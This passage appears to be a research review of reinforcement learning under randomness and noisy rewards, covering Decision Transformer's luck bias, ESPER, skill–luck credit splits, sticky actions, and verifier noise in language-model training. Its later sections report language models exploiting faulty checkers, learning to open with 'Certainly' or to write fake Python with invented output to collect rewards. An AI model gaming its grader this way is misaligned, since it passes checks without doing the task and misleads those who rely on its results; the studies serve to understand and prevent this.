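Paster and colleagues illustrate this with a gambling game that consists of a single choice among three actions. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, so a loss costs 6. The other gamble is worse still, averaging −5, and never pays exactly 1. The recorded player chose each action a third of the time. If someone now asks the agent for a return of 1, it imitates the records that ended with 1, which include every safe game and half of the games with the first gamble. The share of gambles among them is

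$$\Pr(\text{gamble} \mid R = 1) = \frac{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \cdot 1} = \frac13$$

The agent therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is $\tfrac13(-2.5) + \tfrac23(1) \approx -0.17$, although it could get 1 every time. Adding records only brings the share of gambles it imitates closer to one third. The agent does even worse with a higher target, because the safe action never returns more than 1, so any record with a higher return comes from a gamble.

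The agent's behaviour also depends on how often the recorded player chose each action. If the player had chosen the first gamble 80% of the time and the safe action 20% of the time, two thirds of the records with a return of 1 would be gambles, and the agent's average return would be −1.33. Paster and colleagues note that the imitated actions can be arbitrarily bad, depending on the recorded player and the game.

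The problem arises because selecting records by their result removes the losing gambles, so the gamble always wins in the records that remain. Unlike the bias from picking the best of 100 policies, this selection bias does not shrink as the sample grows.

The paper's main theorem identifies which targets an agent can reliably achieve, assuming that the network has learned the records perfectly and that the target occurs in them. A target qualifies if, and only if, knowing that a trajectory met it reveals nothing extra about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. A return of 1 fails this test, since the gamble normally wins half the time but always wins among the records with that return. "Took the first gamble" passes, because the records that meet it include both wins and losses.

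### ESPER: targets without the luck

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each record's actual return with the average return of similar play. Training has three phases:

1. A network sorts the trajectories into clusters. Training rewards it for cluster labels that help predict the player's actions, and penalises it for labels that help another network predict what the environment does next. A label that gives away whether a gamble will win incurs this penalty.
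2. A second model learns the average return of each cluster.
3. An ordinary imitation agent trains on the same records, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling game, the ideal clusters are the three actions, with averages of −5, −2.5 and 1. Asking for an average of 1 then produces the safe action every time.

The researchers built three games involving chance to test this, including the gambling game. In Connect Four, the opponent had a 20% chance of not placing a tile in the rightmost column. Some of the records came from a player that always used that column, which works best when the opponent leaves it open. The third game was a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, in which the agent earned 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The researchers also tested Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which is designed to keep its estimates of each action's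 value low. The table gives the average return over three training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The best possible average is 1 in every game.

| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 (0.24) | 0.8 (0.07) | 0.57 (0.05) |
| CQL | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.7 (0.09) |
| ESPER | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.99 (0.03) | 0.81 (0.06) |

The gambling result is close to the predicted −0.17, given the spread between runs. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% of the records to all 5 million steps made no difference to Decision Transformer, while ESPER's results moved closer to the targets. The Connect Four figure for Decision Transformer is doubtful because the paper's text gives an average return of no more than 0.2, equivalent to winning about 60% of games, but ESPER does better than either figure.

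The researchers ran each method only three times, on games designed to expose the weakness of imitating high returns. Still, the mathematics predicts this failure, and the gaps are large. The case for ESPER in particular is weaker, because CQL also solved the gambling game, simply by estimating averages. ESPER also has to learn how the environment behaves, which may be hard in a complicated one, and its first phase trains networks against each other, which makes training sensitive to settings. On the gambling game, agents did worse when their cluster labels leaked information about the outcome, as the theorem predicts.

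Paster and colleagues think the problem stayed hidden because most standard tests, including Atari games and simulated walking robots, are deterministic or nearly so. Later papers have accepted this explanation without testing it much further. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) makes the same criticism of standard tests and offers a set of randomised Atari games as an alternative. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) lists Decision Transformer among the methods that fail to separate an agent's influence on the reward from the randomness of the environment. Neither paper trains a return-conditioned agent.

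### Splitting a return into skill and luck

ESPER removes luck from the target. Another approach is to remove it from the credit that each action receives. Pan and Schölkopf do this with their split of a return into an average, skill and luck. After each action by the agent, nature, the imaginary second player, picks the next situation $s_{t+1}$. For any policy $\pi$, the realised return $G$ is then exactly

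$$G = V^\pi(s_0) + \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t A_t}_{\text{skill}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^{t+1} B_t}_{\text{luck}}$$

Here $V^\pi(s_0)$ is the policy's average return from the starting situation, $A_t$ is the advantage of the agent's action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. The new term is nature's advantage:

$$B_t = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s_t, a_t)\, V^\pi(s')$$

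Here $p(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ follows action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, so $B_t$ measures how much better the new situation is than the average of those that could have followed the same action. The skill terms average to zero over the actions the policy could choose, and the luck terms average to zero over the situations that could follow each action.

The gambling game shows what this achieves. A player that picks each of the three actions a third of the time averages −2.17. Its possible records with the safe action and the first gamble split as follows:

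| Record | Return | Average | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | −2.17 | +3.17 | 0 |
| First gamble, won | 1 | −2.17 | −0.33 | +3.50 |
| First gamble, lost | −6 | −2.17 | −0.33 | −3.50 |

Decision Transformer treats the first two records as equally good examples of how to earn a reward of 1. Separating skill from luck gives the safe action a large positive score and the gamble a slightly negative one, whether or not the gamble won.

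A learner must estimate these quantities because it observes only the returns. Pan and Schölkopf choose the estimates that best reproduce the observed returns, subject to the rules that skill and luck each average zero. The rule for skill is easy to enforce because the policy's probabilities are known. The rule for luck requires the probabilities of nature's moves, so they train another network to summarise the possible transitions as a small set of codes. In a deterministic game the luck terms are all zero, so this network is unnecessary. Pan and Schölkopf report that in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, leaving out the corrections for data from other policies can worsen results.

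The split between skill and luck is exact only if the averages are right. A learner whose record contains only one gamble, a winning one, can't tell that +3.5 of the return was luck. It would have to play again or find more records. The method makes better use of the available data, but it doesn't solve the problem of a small, reused record.

### The SkillLuck test

Li and colleagues built a small game to test whether a learner that separates skill from luck also finds better policies. Their method compares a game with a replay in which some of the agent's actions differ but the luck stays the same wherever possible.

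One of their simplest examples shows why this helps. The return is 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if the agent picks the better of two actions. The coin gives the return a standard deviation of 50, so a single game gives almost no information about which action is better. But if the simulator replays the game with the same coin flip and the other action, the two returns differ by exactly 1. When many actions contribute to a result, the method changes different subsets of them and divides the credit using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Li and colleagues prove that the method leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, so it affects only the noise in learning.

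The test game, SkillLuck, lasts 100 steps and offers two actions at each. The first action picks one of two branches:

- On the luck branch, a coin flip at the second step pays either about 0.91 or nothing. No later action makes any difference.
- On the skill branch, the last action decides everything. One option pays 1 and the other pays nothing.

Rewards are discounted by 0.1% per step, so a reward of 1 at the end is worth about 0.91 at the start. The skill branch is worth about 0.91 to an agent that has learned the right last action, and the luck branch is worth half that. But an agent that still picks its last action at random averages about 0.45 on either branch. Its average reward therefore doesn't initially favor the skill branch, and it could settle on the luck branch before learning that the last action matters.

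The researchers also added normally distributed noise to every reward. With a standard deviation of 3 per reward, the noise in a full game's return has a standard deviation of about 29, while the gap between the branches is at most 0.45. An agent that judged the branches by their average returns would need roughly 4,000 games on a branch just to reduce the error in its average to the size of the gap, but each run was limited to 3,000 games.

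Li and colleagues compared their method with ten others over 50 runs per setting. A run succeeded if the policy gave the right action a probability above 90% at every decision that mattered, for 200 games in a row. Without added noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better. Hindsight credit assignment, which judges an action partly by what happened later, failed even without added noise because both branches end with the same observation. At a noise level of 3, the new method beat all the others. The methods that failed at this level included REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used method that limits the size of each update and trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns.

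Li and colleagues predicted that methods unable to pass credit back over many steps would choose the lucky branch, but they report success rates, not the branch each failing run chose. A run could also fail by never settling on a branch, or by choosing the skill branch and not learning the last action. The test is therefore good evidence that fresh noise can keep ordinary methods from learning within a realistic amount of training, but much weaker evidence that they failed by choosing the lucky branch.

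Another experiment in the paper comes closer to showing policies that commit to an action by chance. In this game, only the first of 100 actions matters, and the noise on every reward has a standard deviation of 10. Over 1,000 runs, the new method succeeded every time, REINFORCE about 58% of the time and PPO about 5%. Li and colleagues write that REINFORCE "drifts randomly in parameter space". With two possible actions, 58% is only a little better than guessing, so many of the failed runs probably settled on the wrong action because of early luck. Chung and colleagues found the same danger in the two-armed bandit. A smaller step size and many more games should help, since each game has new noise.

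The comparison with Pan and Schölkopf's approach is less one-sided than Li and colleagues suggest. The ordinary advantage gives the first action the same credit on both branches. They count this as a fault, but it fairly describes an agent that plays at random, for which the branches are worth the same. The new method gives more credit to the skill branch because it also considers what the first action could achieve with a better last action.

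The method's main practical limit is that it requires a simulator. A live market or a conversation with a person can't be replayed. In SkillLuck each real game came with one simulated replay, which doubled the number of steps per game but reduced the number of games at least fourfold. The replay can reuse the original game's luck only where the two match. If a changed action leads to a new situation, the simulator has to draw new luck from there on. Li and colleagues have so far trained agents only in very small games.

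### Language models in small random games

Language models that act over several turns face the same kinds of luck. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters on three small games. In Bandit, the player chooses once between options with random rewards. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid of ice and may slip. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle with no randomness, but some moves can't be undone. The researchers also trained a larger model on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

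Training often went well at first and then collapsed. In Bandit, the model initially reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might imply about their rewards. Later, it repeated the same phrases and went straight to the same choice. Wang and colleagues call this an Echo Trap, in which training strengthens whatever reasoning pattern was rewarded locally until the model stops trying anything else.

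The evidence doesn't support blaming luck for the collapse, because runs on Sokoban, which is deterministic, collapsed too. The researchers also didn't compare one game with and without its randomness, which would be the natural way to isolate the effect.

The clearest sign that randomness mattered was that PPO lasted longer than GRPO before collapsing in Bandit and Sokoban, while GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake. Wang and colleagues suggest that the random slipping in Frozen Lake makes it hard for PPO's critic to predict returns, which may destabilise training. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic. This explanation is plausible, but evidence from one game isn't enough to confirm it.

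Collapse usually came with some warning. In the PPO run on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards across attempts at the same task dropped sharply around step 40, while the average reward held up until about step 90. So the researchers tried training only on the tasks whose rewards varied most. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it for the whole run.

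*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, describes a subtler failure called template collapse, in which a model's reasoning can look varied when it answers one prompt repeatedly and yet be nearly the same for every prompt. To detect it, the researchers check whether a piece of reasoning is more probable given its own prompt than given the other prompts in the batch. This measure correlated with final performance at +0.39, while the more common measure, the randomness of the model's output, had a correlation between −0.11 and −0.14.

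In *RAGEN-2*'s explanation, each update combines useful differences in reward, noise from the model's own sampling and from the environment, and regularisation. Regularisation here means the standard penalties and bonuses that keep the model near its starting point and its output varied, regardless of the prompt. When all the attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the useful part is small and regularisation dominates. *RAGEN-2* therefore also selects tasks whose rewards vary widely between attempts, and reports gains in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

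For games of chance, this filter has an awkward side effect. The variance of the reward $R$ on a task has two sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{behaviour}]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \text{behaviour})\big]$$

The first term comes from differences in behaviour, and the second comes from luck. If a fair coin flip sets a task's reward to 0 or 1 whatever the model does, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible for such rewards. A deterministic puzzle that the model solves once in ten attempts has a variance of 0.09. The filter would keep the coin flip and might discard the puzzle, though the model can learn only from the puzzle. *RAGEN-2* lists environmental randomness as noise and recommends filtering out noisy prompts, but reward variance alone can't identify them. The filter did help in Frozen Lake, so it can still work in a game where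 skill matters a good deal. The problem would be more serious in a task such as trading, where luck accounts for most of the variance.

### Memorised moves and sticky actions

Randomness caused the problems described so far, but removing it from a game causes another, because an agent can then get a high score without learning to play. If the game always starts the same way and responds identically to the same actions, a fixed list of button presses that scored well once will score well again, even if the agent ignores the screen.

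*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018), a paper on how to test agents in Atari games, drew attention to this problem. Its remedy is sticky actions, which means that the game has some probability of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Even a low probability is enough to ruin a long list of memorised moves. If each press had a 10% chance of going wrong, a list of 100 presses would run exactly as planned about once in 38,000 attempts. An agent that watches the screen can adjust when a press goes wrong, so training favours policies that react to what happens in the game.

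Sticky actions put the agent in positions that a memorised list of actions wasn't made for. Noise on the reward would slow learning, but the list would still put the agent in the same positions and earn the same average reward.

This protection can also lower scores, by an amount that depends on the game and the agent. Barsainyan and colleagues tested DreamerV3 and STORM, two agents that build a model of the game and learn partly by practising in that model. They trained each for 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, with three runs per setting. In one random variation of Breakout, the ball has a 15% chance of bouncing off a block without destroying it or earning points. Random events of this type reduced Breakout scores to 15% of their usual level. The drop is far larger than the lost points alone would explain, so the randomness must have made the game much harder to learn.

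Both of the agents' models of the game underestimated how much outcomes varied, which was part of the problem. The size of the error rose from about 1.3 in the ordinary game to over 300 in the game with random events. An agent that practises in such a model sees too little variation in outcomes and may become too confident in plans that depend on luck.

These results are rather noisy. DreamerV3's average score in ordinary Breakout was 61 with a standard deviation of 42, and three runs are too few to estimate such a variable score precisely. Two hours of play is also too short to distinguish agents that would never learn from agents that needed longer. Randomness hurt performance less in Boxing, where a player can step back and recover from a mistake.

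### Habits that only work on the usual path

An agent that reacts to what it observes can still rely on the wrong cues. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe how an agent's own policy can create misleading correlations. They call this policy confounding.

Their main example is a maze with two goals at the far end. A green or purple signal, visible only at the start, shows the agent which goal to reach. The agent gets a reward of 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. It can see its position throughout, and it has a memory, so it could remember the colour until the end.

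A well-trained agent takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, so its position reveals which colour it saw. It can therefore forget the signal and still choose the right goal every time, as long as it never leaves its path.

To test whether this happens, Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in the ordinary maze, then added ice in the middle that moved agents from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. Returns dropped because agents that had slipped could no longer choose the correct goal. The new routes were possible in the original maze, and an agent that remembered the signal could have finished from either path. But once the agents had settled on their usual routes during training, remembering the signal no longer improved their returns.

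The agent developed this habit because it stopped visiting the situations that would have shown why the signal mattered. The reward was accurate and the policy was optimal in the training maze, so neither a faulty reward nor bad luck was the cause. Early in training, the agent moved more or less at random, and its position was a poor guide to the colour. The two became correlated only as the policy became more consistent.

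Suau and colleagues argue that the same mechanism explains several earlier findings. Agents in deterministic games have learned to rely on the clock, their own posture or the sequence of their previous actions, because each can reveal how far the game has progressed. These cues are useful only while the agent follows its routine. The researchers also prove that predicting rewards along one policy's usual path never requires more information than predicting them across the whole game, and sometimes requires less. A network that learns to ignore inputs it does not need on that path can therefore discard information it will need later.

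Random slips during training would break the link between position and colour, making it worthwhile to remember the signal. Suau and colleagues suggest some existing techniques that may reduce the problem but say they have no complete solution.

### When randomness hurts and when it protects

Copying a lucky gamble and memorising a list of button presses are closely related mistakes, because both work only if what happened in one game happens again. In a deterministic game it does, which is why Decision Transformer does well on standard tests and why memorised moves can earn high scores there. In a game with chance it may not, and the effect on learning then depends on whether the agent encounters the failures during training.

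When a policy-gradient agent trains live under sticky actions and its memorised moves go wrong, it receives a low return and becomes less likely to repeat them. Decision Transformer's training records also include losing gambles, but it learns to associate them with a lower target return. When given a target return of 1, it imitates only the wins. Adding randomness to the games that produce the records would therefore tend to make a return-conditioned agent worse, while adding it to live training can make a policy-gradient agent more robust.

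Randomness protects against memorisation only if it changes the situations the agent meets. Slips and sticky actions do this, as does domain randomisation in robotics, which varies the simulated physics. The extra reward noise in SkillLuck did not prepare the agents for new situations and only made the better branch harder to find. Barsainyan and colleagues point out that even an agent that copes with sticky actions may fail when something else in the game becomes unpredictable.

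Too much randomness can make an agent hard to train. If chance altered half of its moves, its returns would be weak evidence of how good its choices were. None of these experiments identifies the best amount, which probably differs a lot between a forgiving game like Boxing and an unforgiving one like Breakout. The random events also need to be new each time the game is played, or an agent can memorise them along with its moves.

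## Experiments that corrupt the rewards of language models on purpose

Researchers can rarely calculate the best policy for a language model and check whether the model has found it, as they can for an agent in a small game. Instead, they take tasks with known answers, such as sums or short programs, and falsify some of the rewards. They train one copy of the model on the true rewards and another on the falsified ones, then grade both with the true checker.

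Published experiments disagree about how much false rewards harm a model, mostly because the teams falsified the rewards in different ways. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a model lost very little performance when a fifth of its rewards were false. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found large losses.

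### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether false rewards change only the rate of learning or also where it ends up. Their analysis uses two properties of the grader. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The difference is

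$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect grader has $J = 1$, and a grader that ignores the answer has $J = 0$. If $J$ is negative, a wrong answer is more likely to earn a reward than a right one.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. For GRPO with small steps, Rad and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is training time and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The fraction $J/\sigma(p)$ is the average gap in advantage between right and wrong answers. One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because learning requires both right and wrong answers to compare, and the other converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability.

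Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. At $J = 0$ the model only drifts. Rad and colleagues sum up the positive case as "rate, not fate", because the noise delays the result without changing it.

If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, its TPR is 0.7 and $J = 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. When half of the model's answers are wrong, the grader rewards 45% of all answers, $\sigma$ is about 0.5, and $p$ falls half as fast as it would with a perfect grader. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that $J = 0.5$ requires roughly twice as many steps.

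That rule is too optimistic for the later part of training. According to the equation, cutting wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long with this grader as with clean rewards, and cutting them to 1% takes about 5 times as long. With a perfect grader, rewards become nearly identical as the model improves, so $\sigma$ shrinks and GRPO's division by it speeds up late training. With 30% false negatives, $\sigma$ levels off at about 0.46. A training run of fixed length can therefore end with lower accuracy even if the noise would make no difference with unlimited training.

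To test the boundary at $J = 0$, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on Python coding problems for two epochs (passes through the data). They varied $J$ by changing how often the grader erred. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts. This is good evidence for the boundary but weaker evidence for the claim about the final result. Gupta and Joshi list some of these accuracies. At $J = 0.3$, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. The noisy runs had not caught up after two epochs, though they might have with more training.

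In the equation, the two kinds of error can have somewhat different effects, because $\sigma$ depends on their mix. A model that is wrong 80% of the time should learn about 13% faster with 20% false positives and 50% false negatives than with 50% false positives and 20% false negatives, although $J$ is 0.3 in both cases.

The more important assumption is that a grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. This assumption fails if a certain phrase can fool the grader, or if the grader has the wrong reference answer for one question.

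### Flipping one answer, one test or a whole group

Plesner and colleagues kept the noise random but varied which errors occurred together. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and evaluated them on 90 others. During training, a model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. The researchers flipped test results between pass and fail in one of four ways: one test for one program, all tests for one program, one test for the whole group, or all tests for the whole group. They drew new random flips each time a problem came up.

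With whole-group flips, Qwen3 8B's score fell little until the noise rate reached 40%. Without noise, it averaged 0.890 over two late evaluations. The score stayed within 1 percentage point of that at noise rates from 5% to 20%, lost 2.0 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The losses at the lower rates are smaller than the uncertainty, though. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

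The other ways of flipping usually did more damage. The table gives the final scores at a noise rate of 10%.

| What the flip affects | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests, whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test, one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Most of these comparisons rest on one or two training runs, so the exact gaps are unreliable. But we would still expect whole-group flips to do less harm. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is $(1-2q)$ times the true one. At 10% noise, the average update keeps 80% of its strength.

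Flipping the rewards of individual programs can create a contrast within a group where none existed. Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct. Flipping the whole group's rewards gives every program zero, and GRPO makes no update because the rewards are identical. If each program instead has its own 10% chance of a flip, at least one is wrongly marked in 57% of such groups. When exactly one is wrongly marked, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38. These false contrasts average out over many groups, but they add a lot of noise to individual updates.

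Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for all four answers to a question together, because they argued that flipping individual answers would only slow training and have little effect on the final result. The results of Plesner and colleagues suggest that flipping them together was the milder test, at least under GRPO. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of each group's rewards, and this may account for part of the disagreement.

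Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems. With clean rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of test questions, rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. It reached 72.02% when the rewards were flipped on 40% of the training questions, but training collapsed at 50%, where $J$ is zero.

If the same questions stayed flipped from one epoch to the next, the model could memorize the false rewards. It had little chance to do so in this experiment, because the published curves cover 150 steps with a batch size of 128, or at most 19,200 questions, about a third of one pass through the data. Each flip was in effect a one-time event, much like the redrawn flips of Plesner and colleagues.

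Tolerance also depended on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability before training. In another experiment, they rewarded Qwen for using any of 40 phrases such as "we know that" and never checked its answers. It peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, then declined as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. This supports the idea that much of the rise from 5% to 70% came from skills Qwen already had, which would make it a rather weak test of how noise affects learning something new.

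### Labels that stay wrong

The dispute over wrong labels began with *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with deliberately bad rewards and reported gains of 24.6 points from rewarding wrong answers and 21.4 from random rewards, compared with 28.8 from true rewards.

Zhu and Kang re-examined the supposedly wrong answers used as labels in that study. The same Qwen model had generated them, and an automatic checker had marked them as incorrect. In a random sample of 20, eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checker failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

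To clean the whole set, Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, used a program to compare the labels with these lists, and had a second language model judge the labels that still looked wrong. They inspected samples by hand to correct the judge, and the final sample of 100 contained no errors. This process removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. The true share of right labels may be higher than 16.4%, since at that share a sample of 20 would contain eight or more right labels only about 1% of the time.

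After the correct labels were removed, a model trained on the remaining wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean labels. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

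Zhu and Kang go a bit too far in calling the earlier findings invalid. If clean training gains about 29 points, as it did in *Spurious Rewards*, a loss of 9 still leaves a gain of about 20 from labels that are all wrong. The finding that this particular model can improve without useful information about its answers largely holds, but the claim that wrong labels are almost as good as right ones does not.

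Wrong labels also differ from flipped rewards in that a wrong label rewards only one wrong answer to a question, while a flip rewards all of them. If the model never gives that one answer, all its attempts earn zero and training on the question doesn't change the model. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* uses this to sort labels into those that can affect training and those that can't. The wrong labels in the maths experiments were the model's own mistakes, so it was fairly likely to repeat them and be rewarded. Zhu and Kang describe the result as a loop in which training reinforces errors the model already tended to make.

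This helps compare noise rates across studies. $J$ is higher when half of all labels are wrong than when rewards are flipped on 40% of questions, even though the noise rate is higher too. This is because few wrong answers match the wrong labels. The values of $J$ below are derived from each study's design.

| Study | Falsified rewards | $J$ | Loss against clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 20% of groups flipped, redrawn each time | 0.6 | under 1 point |
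| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups flipped, redrawn each time | 0.4 | 2.0 points |
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of questions flipped, under one pass | 0.2 | 3.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang | 50% of labels wrong, fixed throughout | just under 0.5 | over 3 points |
| Zhu and Kang | all labels wrong, fixed throughout | 0 or slightly below | 9.0 points |

The tasks and models differ, so small gaps mean little. Still, the wrong labels reduced performance about as much at $J$ near 0.5 as the flips did at 0.2. One likely reason is that Zhu and Kang trained for three epochs, and each wrong label rewarded the same mistake on every pass. They criticise Lv and colleagues on similar grounds. Most real checkers are fixed programs, so they repeat the same errors rather than making random ones.

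The last row of the table also shows a limit of Rad's equation, which predicts drift or collapse at those values of $J$. The model did collapse when Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as labels, ending 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. But when the model trained on its own mistakes, its first attempts still improved. The equation treats each question separately, so it leaves out habits that carry over between questions, such as writing the answer in the expected format.

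Real datasets can contain many errors without anyone adding them. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions in everyday language into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracies 5 to 12 points lower than training on the corrected ones.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as whether the text contains a certain word.

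The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimal numbers. Each question appeared only once, so neither model could memorise labels. They then added one fault at a time to an otherwise perfect checker. The table gives the share of 500 new questions that each trained model answered correctly, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
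|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

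Rejecting right answers for their format did almost no harm, because the models learned to avoid that format. The random errors mostly did little harm too, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Egashira and colleagues classify this as a delay, but the model hadn't caught up by the end of training.

The keyword faults were much worse, even though few answers contained the keywords at first. With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then do the sum more or less correctly. Once nearly every answer contained the word and so earned a reward, the models had nothing left to learn from. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like Python code and then invented its output. The reward reinforced both the code and the invented output, and accuracy collapsed.

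To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measure how good the answers containing a trigger really are. They take the advantage that a perfect checker would give each answer $y_i$ and average it over the set $S_t$ of answers that contain trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

If $C(t)$ is positive, answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, with one OLMo training run for each. "To the result" initially appeared in 12.1% of answers and had a $C$ of 0.27, since it tends to occur in careful working. When it was rewarded, accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common but had a $C$ of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the instructions instead of answering, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar $C$ but appeared in only 5.9% of answers.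 It faded away before the model could exploit it, and accuracy reached 89%.

These results seriously undermine $J$ as a measure of how dangerous a checker is. The "python" checker accepts every right answer, so its $J$ is one minus its false-positive rate. This $J$ is close to 1 at the start and never negative, yet training collapsed. In another test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which put $J$ near zero at the start, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change during training, but no single value of $J$ can describe a checker that accepts some wrong answers far more often than others, because the model can shift towards those answers.

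The damage also depends on how reliably the trigger is rewarded. When "python" received its false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

Some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose the Python-style answers are always wrong and the trigger works with probability $f$. Those answers then earn an average reward of $f$, while ordinary answers earn the model's accuracy on ordinary sums. At $f = 1$, ordinary answers can never earn a higher reward. At $f = 0.8$, they earn more once accuracy passes 80%, which Qwen can only just reach. Its run started to collapse, then recovered after about 100 steps. At $f = 0.5$, the model needs only 50% accuracy. Both models started at about 20%, so Python-style answers still earned more at first, and presumably the models got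 better at sums before they came to rely on those answers. The triggers that had caused a plateau, such as "Certainly", also did less harm when they worked less often.

This largely reconciles the studies. A random flip gives the model nothing to exploit, because no choice of answer makes the flip more likely. A wrong label can teach the model a mistake, but mainly on one question. A trigger word works on every question, so the model can collect all the false rewards by learning a single habit, even if it never sees the same question twice.

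The evidence comes from one arithmetic task with artificial faults, so the exact numbers won't apply to other settings. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo, but it depended on what the model already tended to write. The fault had no effect on an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, which never wrote "python" during training.

Using a perfect checker every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the damage from faults that had caused a plateau. For "python", the checker was needed every second step.

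### Correcting the rewards

If a grader's error rates are known, it seems natural to adjust the rewards for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give two ways of doing this. Let $\rho_0$ be the false-positive rate, $\rho_1$ the false-negative rate and $\tilde R$ the reward from the faulty grader. Their backward correction replaces it with

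$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

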